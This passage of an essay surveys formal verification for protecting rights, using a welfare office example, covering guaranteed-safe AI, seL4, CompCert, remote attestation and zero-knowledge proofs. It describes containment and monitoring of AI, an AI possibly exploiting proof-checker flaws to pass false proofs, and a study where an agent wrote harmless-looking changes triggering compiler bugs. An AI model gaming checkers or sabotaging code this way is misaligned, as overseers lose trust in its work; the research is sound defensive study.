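∀h ∈ H: Traces(C ∥ h) ⊆ φ

The method is sound because the proof covers the claimant's actual behaviour, however unlikely, as long as it is in H. Enlarging H can never make a false guarantee provable, so a cautious modeller includes everything a person could conceivably do.

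However, this caution may leave nothing worth proving. Suppose the office wants to guarantee that no eligible person ever loses a payment and that payments to ineligible people eventually stop. Two claimants with identical files never answer their letters. One is in hospital and still qualifies, and the other has moved abroad and does not. No software can meet both guarantees, because it has the same information about both claimants and so has no basis for treating them differently. If it suspends both, it breaks the first guarantee, and if it keeps paying both, it breaks the second.

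The modeller may be able to make both guarantees provable by shrinking H, for example by assuming that every eligible claimant who receives a letter replies within 14 days. But the guarantees would then no longer cover the claimant in hospital. Whoever chooses H therefore decides whom the guarantees protect, and should have to defend that choice to the people left out.

One compromise is to assume a range of probabilities. If the ministry is confident that between 90% and 98% of eligible claimants reply in time, a verifier can prove that at most 10% will lose their payments by missing the deadline. That figure is worth calculating because a minister may find it alarming.

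### How small errors weaken a long guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the property holds in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If every check of a claimant counts as one step, New Zealand's ministry would take 10,000 steps in about 11 days. The table shows the probability for other values.

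| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 330,000 steps (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

These are lower limits, since a wrong model does not always lead to a violation. For example, a letter may go astray when the claimant was going to call the office anyway. But the formula is valid only if the limit applies to the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right until then. If 1 in 10,000 is only the overall chance of an error at each step, every run of 10,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the guaranteed probability would be zero.

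It is also unclear how a ministry would get its value of ε. To be 95% confident that ε is below 0.0001, it would have to compare about 30,000 of the model's steps with reality and find no errors. The proof was supposed to improve on this kind of testing. The testing would also miss a mistake like the forgotten exemption for the heating supplement, which affected thousands of people at once.

### A short list of prohibitions

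A specification would need less from its world model if it only had to exclude a few outcomes, rather than capture everything people value. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the GS AI paper, proposed this in December 2022 under the pen name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can identify a set of understandable features of the world's possible histories, each with a score of 0 or less, such that humanity is very likely to survive if all the scores stay near 0, and keeping them there is feasible. *Safety first* gives his analogy that people who know nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

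Let Q be the property that all the scores are near 0. Dalrymple expects it to lie somewhere between a complete ethics and a bare ban on extinction:

all principles people would endorse on ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ do not kill everyone

The gap between the two ends is very wide, and an AI could satisfy some versions of Q while closing every newspaper. The hypothesis is about survival, so anyone who wants to use it for rights has to add those rights to the list. Dalrymple compares the list to law, arguing that increasingly formal lines around what is definitely bad have done much to reduce bad things. He also wants Q to secure some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. That clause is closer to a positive right and might cover a welfare payment.

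The plan also needs what davidad calls scientific sufficiency, meaning a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that people understand as well as existing science. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* ranks building it among the most ambitious scientific projects in human history. The world model would be a set of models, and a plan would have to pass in all of them. According to a summary in the comments on Dalrymple's proposal, the difficulty is that the set must be wide enough that every harmful plan fails in at least one model, but narrow enough that some useful plans pass in all of them. The welfare office faces the same choice with H. In a comment on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, one reader doubts that any finite list of duties would be enough.

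### Drawing a line around a person

Dalrymple's optimism rested largely on attempts to define the boundaries of living things mathematically. Andrew Critch's definition, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world into four parts. For a person, they are roughly:

- V, the inside, such as organs and thoughts
- P, the passive boundary, through which the world affects the person, such as eyes and ears
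- A, the active boundary, through which the person affects the world, such as speech and movement
- E, the environment, which is everything else

Write I(X; Y | Z) for how much learning Y would help somebody predict X if they already knew Z. With primes for the next moment in time, Critch's two kinds of boundary crossing are:

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

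Infiltration is zero if the environment influences a person's inside and actions only through the passive boundary. Giving a sleeping person an injection would raise infiltration. Exfiltration is zero if the person's inside affects the world only through the person's actions. A scanner that read thoughts would raise exfiltration. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* connects zero exfiltration with privacy, and it resembles non-interference with the person's mind as the secret.

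Critch does not count every crossing as a violation. If two single-celled organisms each open up, through their own decision processes, to exchange DNA, neither has violated the other's boundary. The same reasoning distinguishes surgery from assault. Critch links this reasoning to respect for autonomy, which the Belmont Report, an American code of research ethics, requires of scientists who study people.

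A 2022 post by Dalrymple, reproduced in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, is probably the closest anyone has come to a world-model account of negative rights. In it, Dalrymple imagined a "night watchman" AI that would secure a baseline of safety for its citizens and do nothing else. Its score would be that of the worst-off citizen, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall in access to basic natural resources.

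Scoring by the worst case prevents the AI from sacrificing one person for small benefits to many, but it can also lead the AI to violate everyone's rights to prevent one worse violation. Suppose a killing scores −10 and constant surveillance of a person's home scores −2. If the AI can prevent the last killing only by watching every home, it will do so, because −2 is better than −10. If the killing is unavoidable, lesser violations no longer affect the score. Constraints on what the AI may do to each person would rule out the surveillance, but might leave the AI no permitted way to prevent the killing.

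Boundaries also leave out much of what human rights protect. *Safety first* quotes an explanation that boundaries would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which develops inside the body. Suspending a welfare payment causes no infiltration, because nothing enters the claimant's body. A letter that discourages someone from requesting a review causes none either, because it reaches the reader through the eyes, just as an honest letter would.

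The measure can also fail. If guards drug every prisoner every night with the same dose, the drug never varies, so learning about it does not improve any prediction, and infiltration is zero. A boundary made of fixed points in space would no longer contain a person who walked away. Critch's variables describe the complete state of the world, so nobody could calculate infiltration for a real person without first simplifying that description, and the result would depend on the simplification.

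### Can anyone guarantee outcomes in the world?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed in 2023 that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular Python testing tool, objects that this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

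More broadly, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because people who doubted that the AI was safe must now be persuaded that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen.

Engineering experience partly supports the sceptics. NASA's engineers used formal property checking on a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check covered the computer's design, but not the parachute or the Martian weather. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it will never crash. Even a perfect physical theory would need data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody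 can deduce from physics alone.

Proponents of such proofs have three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model weakens the guarantee rather than making it false. Second, an AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

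The first answer works only for uncertainty that somebody has thought to include. The second may be right about attempts to seize power, but many violations of rights require no understanding of the world. Software can cut off a family's payment without modelling what will happen to them. The third is persuasive and has practical value for claimants, because they can challenge an assumption, such as that every delivered letter reaches its recipient, only if somebody has written it down. But threat modelling can also put assumptions in writing. The case for a proof therefore has to be that it covers every consequence of those assumptions, including combinations that a group of experts would miss.

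Both sides favour a mixture of methods, and much of their disagreement disappears when the guarantee is narrow enough. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a fixed list of sequences, the property concerns only what enters and leaves the machine, and engineers could plausibly prove it. Proving that something is "safe for humans" is harder because that property concerns what happens in the body. Similarly, it is easier to prove that software sent a notice than that the claimant knew about it.

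Tegmark has since concentrated on a use of AI that needs less modelling of the world. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he proposes having powerful neural networks write formally verified programs, and deploying those programs instead of the networks. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that explicit programs will match machine learning at what it does best. If that is right, people will keep using the networks for those tasks, and the risks will remain.

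### How Britain's programme changed course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to produce guarantees for real systems. According to Ammann, the original thesis was that the programme would show frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

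In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been chosen. Dropping the plans freed £18 million, which ARIA moved to the programme's mathematical tools.

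The programme, which Ammann now directs, then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. The original plan had allowed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects.

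ARIA's stated reasons for the change are urgency and faster feedback, not a failure to model people. But cybersecurity needs relatively little modelling of people, because a verifier can often assume that an attacker may send any message at all and still prove something useful. Ammann lists energy grids, healthcare triage and epidemiology as possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027. For scientific models in which the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, though a consistent model of welfare claimants could still be wrong about all of them.

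Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser, but in April 2026 he announced that he had turned to a different approach to alignment. It draws on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* covers the change.

### Checking that the model still fits

Because any world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring it while the system runs. The monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a backup system if the two diverge. The backup matters because switching the system off is not always safe, for instance in a moving car. For the welfare office, the backup can simply keep paying everyone and send new cases to officials. A guardian AI is more like the car, since switching it off leaves people unprotected.

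In New Zealand, about 80% of the returned forms needed a staff member's attention, instead of the expected third. Such a monitor could have detected this mismatch quickly. If 16 of the first 20 forms had needed attention, it could have calculated that the chance of a result at least this extreme was only about 1 in 40,000 under the ministry's model. With the authority to pause suspensions, it could have done so before the backlog grew.

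A monitor can also withdraw only part of a guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that finds a promising shortcut it has rarely used. The robot's model predicts no collisions there, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use the route. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data. The welfare office could likewise send a case to an official whenever the claimant's address is more than a year old. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and some of the methods it builds on still need a lot of data and do not scale to large environments.

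Another option is to let guarantees expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. With a model error of 1 in 10,000 per step, a guarantee over 100 steps holds with a probability of at least 99%. But renewing it 100 times without correcting the model lowers the probability over all 10,000 steps to 37%, so each renewal has to include checking the model against new evidence.

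The office's own records may not contain that evidence, because they show both lost and ignored letters as delivered with no reply. To tell them apart, somebody has to ask the people who did not reply. If officials visited 300 of these people, chosen at random, and all 300 had received the letter, the office could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those who did not reply had never received it.

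## What verified software has achieved and where it has failed

Even if every letter reaches its claimant, the notice rule can fail inside the office's computers. The operating system might let another program change a date in the record. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, might get a comparison wrong. Engineers have built a verified operating system kernel, seL4, and a verified compiler, CompCert. Outsiders have since spent years looking for faults in CompCert and similar systems.

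### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls which programs may use which parts of the memory and which devices, so a fault in the kernel can undo every protection that depends on it. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a deliberately small kernel, published a proof of functional correctness. They proved that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows:

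Traces(C code) ⊆ Traces(specification)

Among other things, this means that the kernel never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The project, including the design and much new research, took about 25 person-years. At that pace, a benefits system with a million lines of code would take about 2,700 person-years.

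In the paper *seL4*, the developers assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel all work correctly. Together with the specification and the proof checker, these made up seL4's trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice but are not themselves proved.

More proofs can shrink the trusted computing base. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The team also proved that the kernel enforces access control.

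The access-control proof could help the welfare office, whose gate needs a record of approvals that the AI cannot write to. If the AI and the record run in separate compartments on seL4, the kernel provably prevents the AI from writing to the record, as long as the permissions are set correctly. If the permissions mistakenly let the AI write to the record, the kernel will allow it.

seL4's developers still test the verified kernel. According to seL4's page on its proofs, the proof assumes, but does not prove, that some of the code is correct, so that code is still worth testing.

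### The CompCert compiler

CompCert's main theorem is that the translated program does only what the source program allows. For every source program S whose meaning the C language defines:

Behaviours(compile(S)) ⊆ Behaviours(S)

The proof took about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to Ammann.

Ordinary compilers make mistakes that could affect someone's rights. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a compiler shipped with Ubuntu Linux that translated a five-line function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. A gate that checks whether at least 14 days have passed since a notice could fail in the same way, even if somebody had verified every line of its source code.

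Yang and colleagues wrote a program that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler disagrees with the majority, it is probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

CompCert had bugs too. It translated one comparison with −1 so that it gave 0 instead of 1. That bug and five similar ones were in the compiler's unverified front end. Two more came from CompCert's specification of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert therefore generated numbers that were too large, though the next program in the chain caught them.

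However, Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimize the code and which its developers had verified. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the researchers had tested the version then in development for about six years of processor time without finding a case where it produced wrong code.

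### Attacking a verified helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which produced verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter that can carry a crew. DARPA had expert attackers test the software, and they could not break it, according to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. In the best-known test, the attackers began with control of one part of the helicopter's computer system but could not reach the flight controls.

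A welfare office could treat its AI the same way. It would assume that the AI might do anything inside its compartment, and rely on a proof that the AI cannot get out.

An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that a system is secure, because other attackers might have found a way in. Proofs about software also don't rule out every attack. Ammann lists deceiving staff, misconfiguring a system, tampering with a supplier's products and exploiting physical signals from the hardware as remaining routes. Ammann also cites estimates that only 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. Resistance to attackers also doesn't protect people from orders given by those entitled to give them, as with Robodebt, which was the government's own policy.

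### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence about where verified systems fail. The study examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each has a proof that its protocol, the procedure for keeping the copies consistent, works correctly. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none in the protocols.

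| Where the bugs were | Number | Example | What this could mean at the welfare office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | None | None |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and the users | 11 | A line break in a user's request makes the server carry out extra commands | The gate reads part of a claimant's letter as a command to close the case |
| Specification | 2 | A check tests something that is always true at that point | A rule says that every claimant with a notice on file must have a notice on file |
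| Verification tools | 3 | The proving program crashes and the build program reports success | The office receives a certificate for a gate that nothing has checked |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. One could destroy data because the server erased its old backup before safely writing the new one. Another crashed a server when a second server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory. The proof did not cover running out of memory. A proof that every review gets a decision could similarly leave out the number of reviewers.

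Most of these bugs were in components of a few hundred lines each, at the boundary between proved and unproved parts, even though a trusted computing base usually includes a whole operating system. Testers can therefore concentrate on that boundary, and a toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

They also looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used or well-known systems without proofs. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total, which suggests that the proofs had prevented real errors. But those 12 were only about 2% of the 555 reports sampled. Far more bugs were in data storage (230) and management tools (160), so proving the protocols alone would have left most of the bugs in place.

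According to Fonseca and colleagues, the proved parts did so well because breaking a specification's intended guarantee takes both a programmer's mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier that hides it. This is unlikely if the two mistakes are independent. But if the same team misreads a statute and then writes both the software and φ, as could have happened with Robodebt's income averaging, the mistakes will match.

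One of the specification bugs also involved a disagreement about the meaning of "linearizability", the property IronFleet's developers had set out to prove. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that a server could carry out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. In a welfare office, such a fault could deduct the same debt from a payment twice. The developers replied that linearizability, as they understood it, did not rule out such repetition. If specialists can disagree about a technical term in their own field, lawyers and engineers are even more likely to disagree about "adequate notice".

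The seven-line change also suggests that a specification can be tested by breaking the software on purpose and seeing whether verification fails. The welfare office could remove the line of code that holds back suspensions while a reply is unread. If the gate still passed the altered software, φ would be missing that rule. This method finds only protections that somebody has built into the software but left out of φ, so it could not have revealed the need for New Zealand's heating exemption.

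### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Until recently, few organizations could afford to verify software, but AI has quickly changed this. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to write a program and a proof that it was correct for each of 12,504 specifications. Without special training for the task, they succeeded with 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

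In 2026, general-purpose AI helped a team translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. According to SoTA Letters, the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

∀x: decompress(compress(x)) = x

By October 2026, the scale of verification had grown again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about compiled code, so a compiler error, such as treating 1 as greater than 255, can't invalidate them.

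The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is about 1.5 million lines per library, and 900 times the length of seL4's original proof. No human team could have written that much by hand, but line counts are not a fair measure of difficulty, because the proofs use different tools and a security property is usually narrower than full functional correctness.

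AI has also reduced the work that proofs take in mathematics. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing its proofs in Lean, according to SoTA Letters. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the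 day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

ARIA is now testing whether AI can do the same for software and hardware that societies rely on. Since its programme turned to cybersecurity, it has committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, according to Ammann's programme page. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building and proving a component, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. ARIA wants the attackers because the specification may be incomplete, or an assumption may fail once the software is in use.

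The call also invited teams to verify the proof checkers. With a small checker, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, but an AI searching through enormous numbers of possible proofs may stumble on a flaw in the checker that lets a false proof through. Such a flaw could be as serious as the bug in IronFleet's build program, which could make it report that any program had passed.

### A theorem has an agreed statement

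Nobody needs to read 17 million lines to rely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With ζ for the Riemann zeta function and Re(s) for the real part of a complex number s, the hypothesis fits on one line:

if ζ(s) = 0 and 0 < Re(s) < 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means. A reader has to check that the Lean statement, including its definition of ζ, matches that meaning, and can leave the rest to the proof checker.

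A right has no such agreed statement. The notice rule began as a short formula and needed repeated repairs. Even a perfect formula for welfare payments would be wrong for disability benefits, which require no prior hearing. An AI can prove that a gate satisfies any of these formulas, but it cannot prove which one the right requires.

Making proofs easier to produce could even do harm here. A ministry that once had to make the case for years of expert work might now get a certificate within days that its software follows a badly chosen rule. It could then truthfully tell claimants that the software was verified.

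On the other hand, organizations other than a ministry could now afford a proof. A claimants' group with access to the gate's code could write its own version of φ and have an AI try to prove it. If the proof failed because of a genuine counterexample, the group could take the counterexample to a court or to Parliament. Cheap verification also makes it practical to break the software in thousands of ways and see which changes φ fails to catch. People would still have to decide which of the undetected changes matter.

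### Which parts of a right resemble seL4

seL4 was a good candidate for proof because it is small, its developers could state precisely what it should do, and nearly everything in that statement happens inside the computer. Some of the software that protects rights is similar.

| Component | What engineers could prove | What people would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Nobody opens a medical file through the system without a recorded permission | That the right people have permission, and that users are who they seem to be |
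| Logging | No later action changes or deletes an entry | That entries are true and that every relevant event produces one |
| Deadlines | The software refers every undecided complaint after seven days | The clock, and the date on which a complaint counts as received |
| Vote counting | Each candidate's total equals the number of recorded votes for that candidate | That the recorded votes are the ones people cast |

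Access control is the closest match, since the seL4 proofs already include it. ARIA's call gives as one example target a program that decides which devices on a private network may connect to which others. The goal is to prove that only authorized devices can reach a resource, and that this stays true when devices join, change their keys or lose their authorization. In a welfare office, the last case would cover a caseworker who changes jobs and should no longer see claimants' files. But the example assumes that identities are issued correctly, so the proof would not help if the office gave a login to the wrong person.

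The main property of a log is also easy to state. For any entry e:

□(entry(e) → □ entry(e))

Under the formula, an entry stays in the log once it is added. This would protect the record of a claimant's request for review from deletion, provided nobody can access the disk another way, but it would not help a claimant whose call the office never recorded.

Calculating a deadline takes only simple arithmetic, but the law has to specify how to count the days. If a letter goes out on a Friday evening, a 14-day period might start on Friday, on the next working day or when the letter arrives. Once the legislature or a court has chosen a rule, a verifier can check the calculation for every date, including leap days and public holidays.

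Vote counting may be the best example of a right whose formal statement people already accept. With B for the list of recorded ballots, candidate k's total in a simple election should be:

total(k) = the number of ballots b in B with b = k

Voters can accept this definition whatever else they disagree about. Systems that transfer votes between candidates need a longer specification, with rules for ties and fractions, but election law generally has to spell out those rules for human counters anyway.

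The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found suggest that such a system would be most likely to fail in the scanner that turns a paper ballot into an entry in B, or in the code that passes the totals to the website. Even if the counting program has a perfect proof, election officials still need to check the scanner, which they can do by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the records by hand.

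## Tying the proof to the running system and to amended rules

A verified vote-counting program protects voters only if the election office runs it. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before polling places use it, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) notes that officials have often run newer, uncertified versions because they wanted bug fixes or new functions. A proof likewise covers only one version of a program and one set of rules. People outside the office need a way to tell whether the verified version made a given decision, and somebody has to check the rules again whenever they change.

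### Which program made the decision

A cryptographic hash turns any file into a short fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint. Suppose the welfare office publishes its gate's source code and names the compiler it used. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same bytes, a claimants' group can compile the code itself and compute the program's fingerprint. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible, for instance because the compiler inserts the current time.

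The group still doesn't know what is running on the office's server. Remote attestation addresses this with a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware shields even from the operating system. When the gate starts there, the hardware records its fingerprint. After a decision, the gate gets a signed statement from the hardware containing this fingerprint and a hash of the input and the output. A claimant, or someone helping her, can then check three things:

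- The signature leads back to the chip maker or cloud company.
- The fingerprint is the one the claimants' group computed.
- The hash matches her file and the decision she received.

The hash of the input and output is necessary because ordinary attestation certifies only what software is installed. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that such attestation guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards.

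Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents. It made responses about a third slower. The user's check caught every simulated attempt to alter the guardrail, the signed statement or the response. But one of the guardrails they tested recognized only 54% of unsafe content, and a developer can study a public guardrail to find ways around it. Jin, Duan and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

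Attestation also requires trust in the hardware. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted environments with a device that reads the traffic between processor and memory. The parts cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reported that neither company plans a fix, because both consider such physical attacks out of scope. The need for physical access to the machine would stop most hackers, but it wouldn't stop the welfare office, whose honesty the attestation is supposed to establish. Renting the machine from a cloud company helps, as long as the company doesn't cooperate with the office.

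If the office uses a commercial language model, it can attest its own gate but probably not the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the major providers do not offer attested inference through their public interfaces, though the hardware for it is available.

### Proving one welfare decision without revealing it

Attestation of this kind works best when the program is public. But a tax authority that published its audit criteria would help people evade audits, and a claimant's file is private. Kroll and colleagues propose a scheme that can keep both the rule and the file secret without relying on trusted hardware.

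It uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To commit to a document, the office combines it with a random opening key k and publishes the hash:

commit(document, k) = hash(document, k)

The commitment is binding because the office cannot later find a different document that fits it, and hiding because nobody can work out the document from the hash. The random key is essential for short documents. Without the key, if a decision can only be "suspend" or "keep paying", anyone could hash both and see which one matches.

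Suppose the office's rule allows a suspension if the notice is at least 14 days old, staff have read every reply and no review is open. For Maria, the scheme would work as follows:

1. On 1 January, the office publishes A, a commitment to the program P that contains the rule.
2. On 20 March, P reads Maria's file x, which shows a notice on 2 March, no reply and no request for a review. The office publishes B, a commitment to x.
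3. P returns the outcome y, "suspend". The office publishes C, a commitment to y.
4. The office publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The statement it proves is:

∃ P, x, y, k₁, k₂, k₃: A = commit(P, k₁) ∧ B = commit(x, k₂) ∧ C = commit(y, k₃) ∧ P(x) = y

A journalist can check this proof without learning the rule or anything about Maria. The date of A shows that the office wrote the rule before seeing her file. If the proofs for all claimants refer to the same A, the office has applied one rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity.

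The office can give Maria the opening keys for B and C. If she replied on 10 March, she will see that the reply is missing from the file the office used. If she sues, the court can order the office to open A as well. The office cannot then substitute a milder rule, because it would not match the commitment.

The proof can also cover properties of the decision without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving, for instance, that the decision would have been the same if the person's gender were reversed.

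### Unjust rules and false inputs

Robodebt's income averaging could have passed this scheme's checks, since the government could have committed to the unlawful formula in advance and proved that it applied the formula to everyone. Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Pauline Kim adds in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes, so constraints on the code may not prevent it.

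The equation P(x) = y can also hold when x is false. If Maria's reply is lying unopened in the mail room, the file shows no reply and the proof is valid. Nor does the scheme show that the office used it for every decision. Kroll and colleagues discuss a similar problem in the American visa lottery, where an operator could enter invented applicants and give a winning place to anyone. In the welfare office, a caseworker might stop a payment by hand and publish nothing. The payment system could prevent this by refusing to stop any payment without a valid proof:

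□(stop(c) → ONCE proved(c))

Another difficulty is that proofs of this kind often cover the compiled program rather than the source code that lawyers and auditors have read. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) had an AI agent write harmless-looking changes to 20 software projects that use zero-knowledge proofs. In 11 of them, the agent found a change that was correct in the source code but triggered a known compiler bug, at a typical cost of $40 per project. Four of its 12 successful changes produced a wrong output that the system would still have proved. In one case, a photo editor would have certified an untouched picture as a darkened one. Tan and colleagues also compiled 13 existing programs with the faulty compilers and found no changed results, so the main danger is deliberate sabotage.

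The software that produces or checks the proofs can be faulty too. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six systems that prove the execution of ordinary programs and found 11 bugs in three of them. Tan and colleagues report that the payment service Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026 because of a bug in the proof system it relied on. Both the compiler and the proof system therefore belong in the trusted computing base.

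Maria's rule is a few lines long, but if a language model made the decision, P would be the whole model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6 cents. Proving the run took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and it applies to a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic, whose top-ranked next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time.

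*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the original model and hides its weights, but checks only random samples of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The method also does not check whether the information that outside tools give the model is true. It is simpler to let the model propose a suspension and prove only that the short rule allowed it.

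### What the cryptography assumes

Commitments, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs mostly rely on mathematical problems that have no known fast solution. If the office could find two programs that fit the same commitment, it could run one and show the other to a court. If somebody could forge the hardware's signature, attestation would prove nothing.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods,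 so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the findings affect the signatures used in attestation or any particular commitment or proof system.

Designers can choose which assumptions to depend on. Solberg's system uses hashes and error-correcting codes, while zkLLM, an older system for language models, uses commitments based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Designers can also plan to replace a commitment scheme. The old records stay binding if the office commits to them again under a new scheme before the old one fails.

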